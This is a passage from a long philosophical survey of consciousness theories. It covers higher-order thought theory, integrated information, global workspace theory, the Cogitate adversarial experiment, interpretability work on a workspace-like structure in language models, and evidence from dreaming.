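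Rosenthal answers by appealing to learning. A wine-tasting course gives people new concepts, and afterwards the wine tastes different to them. He argues that if new higher-order concepts can change an experience, then higher-order thoughts may be responsible for how experiences feel in general. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "oaky" is a concept of a property of wine, not of the drinker's mental state. The example supports the claim that concepts shape experience, which a first-order theorist can accept.

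### Experience without the matching perception

Higher-order theorists disagree about the nature of the higher-order state. Some have compared it to perception, an "inner sense" that scans the outputs of the other senses. Peter Carruthers once proposed that a state need only be available to higher-order thought, whether or not the thought occurs, though he has since abandoned higher-order theories. Others treat the higher-order representation as part of the conscious state itself. The disagreement that matters most for sufficiency is about what happens when the first-order state is weak or missing.

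In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, Lau and Brown argue that people sometimes have experiences that their first-order representations cannot account for. One of their cases is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome. Patients with the syndrome are otherwise mentally well but see vivid faces, objects or patterns that they know are not there. In the rare form, the damage includes the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The case is therefore evidence against theories on which visual experience requires feedback to this area. But, as Lau and Brown acknowledge, other visual areas survived in every patient and could be representing what the patients see, so the case is not a clear example of experience without any first-order representation.

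Their other main case comes from experiments by Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues. Participants looked for striped patterns in places they were attending to and places they were not. The experimenters made the unattended patterns stronger so participants could detect both kinds equally well. Participants still reported seeing a pattern more often in the unattended places, whether or not one was there. In a related task, they rated the unattended patterns as more visible, although they were no better at judging which way the stripes tilted.

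Rahnev and colleagues explained this with a model in which attention makes the brain's internal signal less variable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in an attended place the signal averages 0 without a pattern and 1 with one, with a standard deviation of 1. In an unattended place, a stronger pattern raises the average from 0 to 2, but the standard deviation is also 2. The averages are one standard deviation apart in both places, so the signals are equally informative. Now suppose the participant reports a pattern whenever the signal exceeds 1.5.

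| | Reports a pattern that is there | Reports a pattern that is not there |
|---|---|---|
| **Attended** | 31% | 7% |
| **Unattended** | 60% | 23% |

The more variable signal crosses the threshold more often. Lau and Brown attribute the threshold to a higher-order mechanism, because setting it well requires information about the brain's own signals, such as how active they are when no stimulus is present. Against the objection that the threshold affects only what people report, they point out that the effect persisted when the experimenters told participants after each trial whether they had been right. This makes a deliberate reporting strategy unlikely, although an automatic reporting bias could also persist despite the feedback. Since some first-order signal was present throughout, the experiment cannot show that a higher-order representation is sufficient without one.

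Lau and Brown consider two ways to understand such cases. On the view Brown has defended, having an experience consists in having the right higher-order representation, even if there is no first-order state for it to represent. A person who represented themselves as seeing red would therefore have the full experience of red even if nothing in their visual system represented red.

On the alternative view, which builds on earlier work by Lau, the two states jointly determine the experience, as force and mass determine acceleration. The higher-order state represents something like "I am vividly perceiving whatever state F represents", and F supplies the particular shade. Without F, the person would have a sense of seeing a colour, but not any particular one. Lau and Brown suspect that this often happens at the edge of vision, where people seem to see colours but struggle to name them. If they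 are right, a higher-order representation is enough for some experience but not for an experience of red. Lau and Brown regard both views as open and think future experiments may decide between them.

### Fleming's model of "seen" and "unseen"

*Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (Fleming, 2020) presents a mathematical model of how people decide whether they are aware of something. The model's lower level represents possible contents, such as stripes tilted left or right, and its higher level represents only whether there is any content. "Present" covers many possible contents, while "absent" covers only the case of no content.

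To decide between them, the model uses Bayes' rule, which combines prior expectations with how well each possibility would explain the sensory input:

P(present, given the input) ∝ P(present) × Σ [P(content, given present) × P(input, given content)]

The sum runs over all the possible contents, while the calculation for "absent" has only one term. Suppose that "present" and "absent" are equally likely beforehand, and that left and right tilts are equally likely if stripes are present. The table shows how probable each of two invented inputs would be under the three possibilities.

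| | If left | If right | If nothing | Chance that something is present | Left compared with right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% | Equally likely |
| **Input 2** | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 26% | Six times as likely |

With the first input, the model reports seeing something but does not identify it. With the second, it reports seeing nothing, but if it had to guess the tilt, it would choose left with some confidence. People with blindsight, who have lost part of the primary visual cortex, similarly deny seeing things in the affected part of their visual field but guess their properties well.

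Fleming presents this mainly as a model of reports. On a stronger reading, the same higher-order inference is involved in awareness itself. Fleming then treats it as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, because the upper level represents only that something is there, while the lower level represents what it is. This is close to Lau and Brown's view that the two levels together determine an experience.

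The model predicts that the brain actively represents "absent" as well as "present". Fleming cites an experiment in which monkeys learned to report whether a faint shape had appeared. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex signalled that it had and others that it had not, with similar strength and timing. This result fits the model, but a monkey that reports "no shape" may be making a first-order judgement about the screen. To support a higher-order theory, the neurons would have to represent whether the monkey saw the shape, not just whether the shape was there.

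### A thought about a seeing that never happened

If a higher-order thought is enough for experience, it should be enough even when the first-order state it is about does not exist. In a 2011 paper, Ned Block argued that this possibility makes what he calls ambitious higher-order theories, which try to explain phenomenal consciousness, incoherent. Modest theories explain only what makes a person aware of a state. As the blog post *phenomenally hot* describes them, they allow that a sensation may feel like something without the person being aware of it.

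Suppose a woman has the thought "I am seeing red", but nothing in her visual system represents red. According to an ambitious theory, she has the same experience as someone who really is seeing red. Under the transitivity principle, a conscious state is one that its subject is aware of being in. The seeing she is aware of does not exist, so it cannot be conscious. Her thought does exist, but she is not aware of having it, so it is not conscious either. Together, the theory and the principle imply that she is having an experience without being in any conscious state.

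According to Lau and Brown, Rosenthal replied that the non-existent seeing is the conscious state. They compare it to a letter that someone wrongly believes a colleague has written. The person thinks of the letter as being about university policy, so it can be "about" university policy even though it doesn't exist. In the same way, calling the woman's seeing conscious only means that her thought describes her as seeing. Lau and Brown found that some readers think this perfectly sensible and others think it unacceptable.

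Block complained that Weisberg was abusing the notion of "what it is like", and Weisberg (2011) accepted the charge. He argues that higher-order theories explain the sense of the phrase that matters, and that the supposed incoherence arises only if one adopts Block's understanding of it. For Rosenthal and Weisberg, consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears, so if it appears to the woman that she is seeing red, that is enough for her to have the experience.

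This reply removes the contradiction, because the theory no longer requires every experience to involve an existing state that has become conscious. But the theory was meant to explain how an existing perception becomes conscious. It now implies that the experience can be the same without the perception, so its defenders need a separate reason to believe that the thought alone creates the feeling. Some higher-order theorists, including Rocco Gennaro, reject this implication and require both states, which means giving up the claim that the thought is sufficient.

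The difficulty is clearer in the case of pain. Block pointed out that pain is awful, and that it would be strange if a mere thought that one is in pain mattered to us in the same way. Rosenthal cites dental patients who feel pain during drilling although the nerves in the tooth are dead. Once the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration and hear the noise. Rosenthal thinks they had mistaken fear and vibration for pain, and that the thought of being in pain was enough to make them experience it. But the example does not rule out that fear produced a real first-order pain state in the brain, just as expecting relief can reduce pain.

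Rosenthal has since argued in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that higher-order theories do not imply that higher-order thoughts ever occur without their targets, and that a theorist could stipulate that they never do. But if the thought and its target always occurred together, that could not show that the thought alone was enough for consciousness.

Rosenthal also thinks there is good evidence of milder mistakes. In change blindness, people miss a large change in a picture. They may believe they are still seeing the old feature while their visual system is already registering the new one. This is evidence that awareness of one's own perception can be wrong. It does not settle whether that awareness could produce an experience without any underlying perception, because a person looking at a picture has many first-order visual states.

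### Very small systems

Integration theorists face the objection that their theory implies a grid of logic gates would be conscious, and higher-order theorists face a similar objection about even simpler devices. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue that for each leading theory one can build a tiny network that satisfies the theory but that nobody would want to call conscious. If feedback between neurons is sufficient, two neurons that excite each other are conscious. Nine neurons are enough to satisfy a complexity measure that Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998.

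Herzog and colleagues extend the argument to Rosenthal's theory in a single sentence without describing a network for it, but one is easy to design. It could consist of a light sensor that is either on or off and a second unit, the monitor, that copies the sensor's state a moment later. The sensor represents light, and the monitor represents the sensor's state. If the monitor jams in the "on" position while the sensor is off, the device even has a higher-order representation of a state that does not exist.

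Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025) point out in *Meta-representations as representations of processes* that each layer of an ordinary artificial neural network transforms the output of the layer before it. If any representation derived from another counts as higher-order, almost every layer contains a higher-order representation. They think this would make the concept useless for explaining consciousness. Requiring an estimate of confidence as well does not solve this problem, because a standard last step in image-recognition networks already turns the output into probabilities.

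A higher-order theorist could accept that the two-unit device has a very faint experience. That position is consistent, and nobody has observed that the device lacks one. But higher-order theory would then be no more plausible than IIT, which implies that a grid can be conscious.

Another answer, which Lycan gives about the rock, is that the sensor is not in a mental state, so the monitor has nothing suitable to represent. This leaves open what makes a first-order state mental. And anyone who thinks a higher-order state can be enough for consciousness without a target cannot give this answer, because on that view it should not matter what the sensor is doing.

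The most promising answer is that the monitor does not have a thought. To think "I am seeing red", a system needs a concept of seeing and a way to represent itself. A unit that copies another unit has neither. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, argue that this answer leads to a dilemma. If a higher-order thought is just the second stage of a computation, simple programs are conscious. If it is a thought in the everyday human sense, the theory does not specify which other systems could have one. They conclude that the theory needs a definite mechanism, but not that it is refuted.

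The dilemma is awkward because higher-order theorists have good reasons to keep the requirement modest. Brown and colleagues list versions in which the higher-order state is not a complex thought, and one in which it is only an index, a sort of pointer to a first-order state. A modest requirement helps with worries about whether infants and animals could have experiences, but simpler devices can also meet it.

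Kanai and colleagues propose a more demanding requirement that a computer scientist could still implement. They think a higher-order representation should represent the process that turns sensory input into a first-order representation, not just the result. They trained 600 small networks on each of several sets of images or sounds, then trained another network to compress the connection strengths of such networks into short codes. The codes for visual networks fell into different groups from the codes for auditory ones, so the additional network had captured something about the difference between processing images and processing sounds.

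This rules out the monitor, which has no information about how the sensor works. But the additional network receives only the connection strengths, so it represents what kind of processing a network does and not that the network is seeing something now. A higher-order theory requires both. Kanai and colleagues present the work as a first step and leave open whether human brains contain anything similar. Someone who doubts that the monitor has experiences has little reason to think that Kanai and colleagues' network does, so the proposal clarifies the higher-order condition without showing that it is sufficient.

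### How much integration does the theory already assume?

Rosenthal's formula does not mention integration, and the two-unit device shows that a system can meet a simple version of it without any causal irreducibility. Suppose the sensor keeps its present value at the next step, and the monitor takes the sensor's present value. If all four starting states are equally likely, both units end up on half the time and off half the time, so the next state has one bit of uncertainty. The present state of the whole system removes that uncertainty and so carries 1 bit. The sensor carries 1 bit about its own next value. The monitor's present value says nothing about its next one, so it carries 0 bits. On the simplified measure used for the XOR pair:

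φ = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0

The result is zero because influence runs only one way. The full theory of integrated information also assigns zero to a pair of units when only one affects the other. A theory that requires one state to represent another does not require the second to affect the first. Doerig and colleagues add that higher-order theories do not depend on any particular physical implementation. A higher-order theorist could therefore hold that an unfolded copy of a brain, with no feedback, has experiences.

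The theory assumes integration in weaker senses. A first-order state has to influence a higher-order one, at least when the system works normally. If the higher-order state is a thought with concepts, it also needs connections to much else in the system. A system that labels something "red" has the concept of red only if it can use the label, for example to recognise that a tomato and a red traffic light look alike. In Fleming's model, information from every possible content has to converge on one decision about whether anything is present. These requirements mean that the parts must work together, but they don't amount to irreducibility in IIT's sense.

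Higher-order theorists face a trade-off in answering the small-system problem. If they require little of a higher-order representation, it can exist without much integration, but then tiny devices qualify. If they require concepts and a sense of "I", tiny devices no longer qualify, partly because they lack the connections that concepts need. The requirements that make the sufficiency claim more convincing therefore also bring in some integration.

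### One thought about many states

Integration theories seem to have an advantage in explaining the unity of experience. A driver who sees a red light and hears a song has a single experience that includes both, and IIT explains this by saying that the physical system is irreducible. Rosenthal has proposed that one higher-order thought can be about many mental states at once. On his account, the driver's experience seems unified because a single thought, "I am seeing a red light and hearing a song", represents the seeing and the hearing together. Reflection would then produce the unity, even if the seeing and hearing took place in separate parts of the brain with no direct connection.

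The proposal also helps with an objection about how much higher-order thoughts would have to represent. Someone who looks down on a city from a tall building seems to see countless buildings, trees and cars at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rosenthal would need either a separate thought for each detail or a few enormously complex thoughts, and both seem wasteful. Brown and colleagues suggest that higher-order states may use comparisons, such as "this is bluer than that", which would require fewer thoughts. Lau and Brown suggest that a higher-order state can represent a scene as detailed without representing the details. In Sperling's experiment, a participant may represent themselves as clearly seeing all twelve letters without representing which letters they are. The experience would then seem richer than the information behind it. This is plausible for a glance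 at some letters, but less so for someone who studies a painting and takes in many colours and textures together.

Rosenthal's account explains why experience seems unified. Whether it also explains unity itself depends on whether there is more to unity than how it seems. Rosenthal thinks there isn't, because he takes consciousness to be a matter of appearance. Proponents of IIT take it as an axiom that every experience really is unified, so they will regard his explanation as incomplete.

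Rosenthal's account must also explain what makes the driver's thought a single thought. If one brain process represents "I am seeing a red light" and another represents "I am hearing a song", the driver has two thoughts and no representation of the seeing and hearing together. The shared word "I" does not unite them, because two drivers in different cars can also each think "I". The letters in a written sentence about a light and a song have no effect on one another, but a reader puts the meaning together. The driver's brain contains no separate reader, so something in it must be able to use the two contents jointly, allowing the driver to notice, for example, that the light changed just as the chorus began. The account does not require the whole brain to be irreducible, but it does require this much integration within the higher-order thought that is supposed to produce the unity.

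## Does a global workspace also need self-monitoring?

A driver who notices that the traffic light changed just as a song's chorus began must be able to use sight and hearing together. According to global workspace theory, broadcast makes this possible, and the theory's central claim includes neither Φ nor any representation of one's own states. But some leading proponents now write that a conscious machine would also have to monitor itself, which raises the question of whether broadcast without self-monitoring is enough for experience.

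### From specialised processes to broadcast

Global workspace theory starts with processes that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Schwitzgebel's *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* gives the example of the process that turns sound into recognisable speech when someone hears a familiar language. Such processes can do a lot unconsciously. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) describes experiments in which participants processed the written word "four" more efficiently after the digit 4 had appeared without their noticing it. Their brains must therefore have extracted the digit's meaning.

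Isolated processes can reach conflicting results, but an animal can usually follow only one course of action at a time. Contents therefore compete for access to the workspace, the shared broadcasting system. When each eye receives a different picture, people usually see one at a time, while their brains go on processing the other unconsciously. Attention influences which content wins, but it isn't the same as consciousness, because it can also strengthen the processing of something a person never consciously sees.

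The winning content triggers ignition, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* as a surge of activity that begins about a quarter of a second after the stimulus. It spreads through the prefrontal cortex and many connected areas, and strengthens activity in the areas that first processed the stimulus. An unseen stimulus causes only a brief wave of activity in specialised areas. A stimulus right at the threshold of visibility ignites the network on some trials and not on others, with few intermediate responses. Dehaene and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that responded to pictures of the World Trade Center. It barely reacted when the picture appeared for 33 milliseconds. At 66 milliseconds or more it fired strongly, but only on trials in which the person reported recognising the picture.

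Neurons with long-range connections then sustain the content and broadcast it to processes such as memory, planning and speech. This lets a person carry out a series of steps. Dehaene and colleagues cite evidence that only conscious information can pass through successive operations, as when someone multiplies 3 by 4 and then adds 2.

The workspace has limited capacity, so one content can keep others out or delay them. *The No-Report Paradigm* (Duman, Ehmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants counted the passes in a video of a basketball game. Half of them did not notice a person in a gorilla costume walking through the scene.

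### Why broadcast is neither high Φ nor reflection

In *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021) consider workspace theory compatible with IIT, because both fit evidence linking consciousness to widespread, integrated activity in the cortex and thalamus. But the two theories identify consciousness with different properties. In the terms of *From cacophony to hierarchy*, workspace theory is about the computations a system performs and IIT is about its intrinsic causal structure. Tononi's grid has a high Φ but no specialised processes, competition or broadcast, and a workspace program could run on a chip with very little Φ.

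Widening a broadcast need not add integration. In the device with a sensor and a monitor, φ was 0 because influence ran only one way. If a hundred monitors copied the same sensor, the broadcast would be wider, but φ would still be 0. In the brain, the receivers also send signals back, and Baars and colleagues describe the broadcast as two-way. A human workspace may therefore have a high Φ, but workspace theory does not require it.

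Broadcast does not require reflection, which is why Rosenthal classes workspace theory as first-order. If the content "there is a red light ahead" reaches a driver's memory, speech and planning systems, they can all use it without representing that the driver sees the light. A workspace theorist can reply that the driver can now think "I am seeing a red light", but Rosenthal holds that consciousness requires actually having such a thought, which broadcast does not guarantee.

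### The 2017 proposal: C1 and C2

Dehaene and colleagues argue that people use the word "consciousness" for two kinds of computation. They call global availability C1 and self-monitoring C2, and illustrate them with a car that is low on fuel. A driver who notices the warning light can talk about it, remember it and plan a stop. The car's systems do not share the information, so the car will pass a petrol station even if the station is on its map. With C1, these systems could work together on the problem. With C2, the car would also keep track of its own location and fuel consumption, what its programs can do, and how likely each is to succeed.

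C2, or self-monitoring, is a broad category that includes knowing the position of one's body, feeling confident or doubtful, noticing an error, and telling perception from imagination. Tracking one's body requires only a self-model, while feeling doubtful is metacognition. Telling perception from imagination comes closest to the higher-order representation in Rosenthal's theory, because it involves representing a state as a perception. Evidence that a system has one of these abilities is therefore not evidence that it has the others.

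Dehaene and colleagues describe C1 and C2 as orthogonal, meaning that either can occur without the other, even though both depend on the prefrontal cortex in humans. Their example of C1 without C2 is a memory that comes to mind without an accurate sense of how reliable it is. The person can describe the memory and act on it, but it may be false. Their example of C2 without C1 is a typist who slows down after an unnoticed mistake. They argue that people can misjudge how reliable available information is because of how the workspace selects its contents. Unconscious processes track several possibilities and their probabilities, but only one possibility enters the workspace at a time. Information about uncertainty is often lost in this selection, which leaves people overconfident.

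The memory example shows that a content can be available without accurate self-monitoring, but not that it can be available without any. Someone with a false memory may feel sure of it, and that feeling is a judgement about their own memory. A higher-order theorist can add that the person still represents themselves as remembering. Experiments that inactivated parts of the prefrontal cortex give better evidence that availability doesn't require self-monitoring. Dehaene and colleagues report that this inactivation can impair judgements about one's own performance while leaving the performance intact. But some monitoring may remain, and good performance doesn't always require consciousness.

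C1 and C2 can also improve each other. When confidence enters the workspace, a person can keep it in mind, reason with it and tell others about it. Two people who share how sure they are make better joint decisions than either does alone. Self-monitoring helps people choose how to use the information in their workspace. For example, a child doing mental arithmetic may count or try to recall the answer, depending on which method the child expects to work. These benefits are a reason for brains to have both abilities, but they do not show that experience requires both.

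Dehaene and colleagues use blindsight to connect the proposal with experience. People with blindsight cannot report objects that they can locate, so C1 is missing, and they believe they are only guessing, so C2 is impaired too. Their visual experience is apparently missing as well. This fits the idea that experience depends on C1 and C2, but because both are affected at once, it cannot show whether losing just one would be enough to remove experience.

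### Has the position changed?

In 2018 Olivia Carter and six other researchers, including Block and Lamme, objected that neither C1 nor C2 is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues replied that this assumed what the critics needed to prove. They suggested that a machine might have subjective experience if engineers implemented both "jointly and correctly". In their 2017 article, they had concluded only that a machine with both would behave as though it were conscious.

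In 2026, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that a conscious machine should have a global workspace that gives it both C1 and C2. But they also wrote that being conscious of a piece of information consists in its entering the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". Entry into the workspace is C1, so the two statements conflict if they answer the same question. They are easier to reconcile if the first describes the kind of system that can have conscious contents and the second explains what makes one content conscious rather than another.

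Dehaene and Naccache also give a reason for including self-monitoring. To send information where it will be useful, a system needs a model of its own abilities. On this reasoning, self-monitoring (C2) helps the workspace direct information and need not be a separate ingredient of experience.

The position has therefore moved from treating C1 and C2 as two meanings of "consciousness" towards requiring both, and much of that change had already happened by 2018. It resembles the conjunctive view, but the integration it requires is broadcast, not Φ. It also allows C1 to exist without C2, because Dehaene and Naccache believe they have found a system with C1 and no apparent C2.

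### Shea and Frith's argument from confidence

Shea and Frith (2019), in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, argue that a workspace cannot function properly unless the representations it broadcasts have a metacognitive component, and they focus mainly on confidence. The workspace allows people to combine information from sources that do not normally interact, such as sight and memory. To do this well, people must give more weight to the more reliable source, so each representation needs a degree of confidence that can be compared with the others.

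Suppose that a driver remembers the nearest petrol station as being 10 km away, while a half-hidden road sign seems to say 16 km. The memory is typically wrong by 4 km and the reading of the sign by 2 km. If the errors are independent, the standard way to combine the two estimates is to divide each by the square of its typical error:

(10/16 + 16/4) ÷ (1/16 + 1/4) = 14.8 km

If the typical errors were swapped, making memory the more reliable source, the answer would be 11.2 km. If the workspace received only the two distances, the driver would have no basis for choosing between these answers. Confidence ratings out of ten for memory and out of a hundred for vision would not help unless something could convert one scale into the other. Dehaene and colleagues say that humans appear to have the necessary common scale.

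This is a good argument that a workspace needs confidence estimates to combine information well. But a workspace might combine information badly and still make it conscious. If Dehaene and colleagues are right that uncertainty often gets lost on the way into the workspace, people are regularly conscious of badly combined information.

The argument also supports only a modest kind of reflection. A system can treat one source as more reliable than another without representing itself as seeing or remembering. For example, "There is probably a petrol station about 15 km ahead" expresses uncertainty about the road without describing the driver's mental state. *Learning to be conscious* (2019) nevertheless lists Shea and Frith's proposal as an attempt to reconcile workspace theory with higher-order theories, alongside Robert Van Gulick's Higher-Order Global State theory.

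Baars and colleagues reply that workspace theory already allowed for metacognition, and that Baars had described two kinds in 1988. Conscious metacognition is thinking about one's own conscious experiences, for instance while editing a text. In unconscious metacognition, specialised processes monitor the contents of the workspace and interrupt if they detect a problem. When people are completely absorbed in an activity, they seem to have little conscious metacognition, but a fire alarm can still interrupt them. Baars and colleagues think this suggests that unconscious monitoring continues.

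Not all of their examples of monitoring involve reflection. One is a process that distinguishes a real snake from the shadow of a branch in a conscious scene. This process may operate on the contents of the workspace, but it detects a snake rather than a mental state. If this counts as metacognition, then so does almost any process that receives a broadcast and reacts to it, and the claim that a workspace needs metacognition becomes much less informative.

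### The Cogitate experiment

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in *Nature*. Proponents of both theories had agreed in advance on the design and on which results would count against each. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button when they saw particular targets, so most stimuli required no response. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head, or electrodes already implanted in patients with epilepsy.

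The varying durations mattered because the theories differ on how the brain sustains an experience. Proponents of IIT expected activity at the back of the cortex to last as long as the person saw the stimulus. Workspace theorists expected a brief ignition in the prefrontal cortex when the stimulus appeared and another when it disappeared, because each event would update the workspace.

| Prediction | Theory | Result |
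|---|---|---|
| Activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the stimulus | IIT | Supported |
| Areas at the back of the cortex stay synchronised while the stimulus is visible | IIT | Not found |
| The prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees | Workspace | Found for some features, such as category, but not for others, such as which way a face was turned |
| The prefrontal cortex ignites again when the stimulus disappears | Workspace | Generally not found |

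The missing synchronisation is awkward for IIT, because its proponents expect the areas that support an experience to interact for as long as it lasts. The missing second ignition is awkward for workspace theory, although a proponent could reply that participants had little reason to attend to a stimulus disappearing. Neither result refutes either theory's central claim, because the predictions also depended on assumptions about where the human workspace or complex is and what its activity looks like in a recording.

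The experiment did not test whether either kind of integration is sufficient. Every participant was awake, and the stimuli were easy to see. Nobody calculated Φ, and no condition removed reflection while leaving integration in place. Even stimuli that required no response may have led participants to notice that they were seeing a face. Duman and colleagues cite Block's criticism that removing the need to report does not remove metacognitive reflection, and add that people with little to do may let their minds wander. The results help show when and where human brains process what people see, but they would be much the same whether or not experience also required self-monitoring.

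### A workspace-like structure in a language model

Researchers can read and change all of a language model's internal activity, which allows experiments that are not yet possible in a brain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and process them through a series of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers represents what the model has computed so far about a token and its context.

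Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the representations that the model was ready to put into words. They measured how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token or at later ones, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_layer)

Here *h* is the list of numbers at a given layer, and the fraction is the rate at which the final layer changes as *h* changes. Combining J with the model's vocabulary gives a pattern of activity for each token. When a pattern is active, the model is disposed to output that token at some point, though not necessarily next. Averaging over many prompts separates this general disposition from effects that occur in only one context. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the model's activity built from a few of these patterns the J-space. About 25 patterns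 were typically active at once, and they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

Researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word was not in the prompt or the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

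To test for broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the same swap would affect many different tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens does not capture how it represents them.

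The J-space was also especially important for reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space, which carried only 6–7% of the variation, and a part outside it. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the part inside the J-space for another concept's, the replacement was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the part outside.

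Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. While the model worked on a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The model evidently had information about the language outside the J-space, and could use it for a routine task but not for a report.

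In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active patterns at each token across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A narrower removal made the model's language more detached and mechanical when it described its own experience or the experiences of imaginary people. The J-space therefore supports vivid writing about anyone's experience, and the result does not show that the model has experiences of its own.

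### A workspace before self-monitoring?

Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues found a workspace-like structure, the J-space, in the base model too, but the further training changed what it contained. In the assistant, the J-space included reactions to a user's message while the model was still reading it. It also contained "damn" after the model failed to suppress a thought, and "BUT" when the researchers began its answer with text that went against its preferences. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the base model has C1 (global availability) but does not seem to have C2 (self-monitoring).

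If they are right, the base model is a better example of C1 without C2 than a false memory is, and it shows that a workspace can develop before self-monitoring. But the evidence about C2 is thin. "Damn" may reflect a detected error, or the word may simply suit the character the model has learned to play. Dehaene and Naccache themselves call for tests of whether the J-space encodes confidence, errors and the limits of the model's knowledge.

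The base model might also have the kind of metacognition that Shea and Frith require. The strength of a pattern could act as a measure of confidence and affect how later layers combine it with other information. A search for words such as "damn" would not detect this. The base model is therefore not yet a counterexample to their claim that a workspace needs measures of confidence to function well.

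### Doubts about the workspace and about experience

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the models have the whole architecture that workspace theory describes. They found no clearly separate specialised processes, and the broadcast they observed runs forward through the layers rather than in loops. They did find something like ignition. When they gave the model a blend of two country names, early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activity settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache welcome this result but doubt that the model's limits match those of the human workspace. They note that the active tokens seem to express about six coherent ideas, compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory.

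Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three claims in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection that Anthropic commissioned. The weakest is that the model can report some of its representations and reason with them, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of such a stream but are not convinced. The strongest claim is that the stream has the structure of a global workspace, with specialised processes that all receive the broadcast. They doubt that a system without clear modules can have global broadcast in the usual sense.

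The claim about a unified stream matters most for integration, because many representations might each have wide effects through separate mechanisms without influencing one another much. They would then be available without being integrated. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens selects representations by their effects on later output, so it is less surprising that the selected ones are influential. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He was convinced that such models have a kind of working memory, but took no strong view on whether it is like a global workspace.

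Even a complete workspace would not settle whether a system has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this question. Dehaene and Naccache expect it to dissolve once scientists have explained in enough detail how conscious information is processed, but they urge caution in comparing the model with a human, because the model lacks a body and any lasting memory of events. Butlin and colleagues think the findings should modestly raise estimates of the chance that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain. Researchers developed workspace theory to explain how conscious and unconscious states differ in humans, so it may leave out conditions that all humans meet but a language model does not, such as having a living body.

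Comparing the base model with the assistant comes close to testing whether reflection matters, since the two share an architecture and may differ in self-monitoring. But the test would also require a way to tell whether either model has experiences. What the models write about themselves cannot settle this, because the training that may have added self-monitoring also changed what they write.

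## Is there experience when reflection or integration is reduced?

There is no agreed way to tell whether a language model has experiences, but people can usually say afterwards whether they had any. Sleep, anaesthesia, brain damage and meditation affect people's reflection and integration in different ways. If experience persists without one of the two, that one is not necessary, at least in humans. But few of these conditions remove either property completely, so what each case shows depends largely on exactly what the person has lost.

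### Ordinary and lucid dreams

Most dreamers do not realise that they are dreaming, even when impossible things happen. Dreams are most vivid in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. The dreamer perceives a hallucinated world and often feels strong emotions, but has a very poor capacity for self-reflection, according to *Volitional components of consciousness vary across wakefulness, dreaming and lucid dreaming*. *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness* cites reports of REM dreams in which people puzzled over an improbable event or weighed up a decision, so *Dreaming as mind wandering* goes too far when it describes the lack of metacognition as seemingly total.

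In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that they are dreaming. *Lucid Dreaming Frequency Associated With Grey–White Matter Networks* reports that some lucid dreamers can perform tasks and answer an experimenter's questions without waking up. Dreamers who don't know they are dreaming also have experiences, so experience does not require knowing what state one is in. It does not seem to require deliberate introspection either.

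Higher-order theorists can accept both conclusions. A dreamer who runs from a wolf and takes herself to be awake may well represent herself as seeing a wolf. She is wrong about her state, but Rosenthal's theory requires only an unconscious thought to the effect of "I am seeing a wolf", and the thought need not be accurate. She may instead represent the wolf and nothing about her own mind. Her report on waking would probably be the same in either case.

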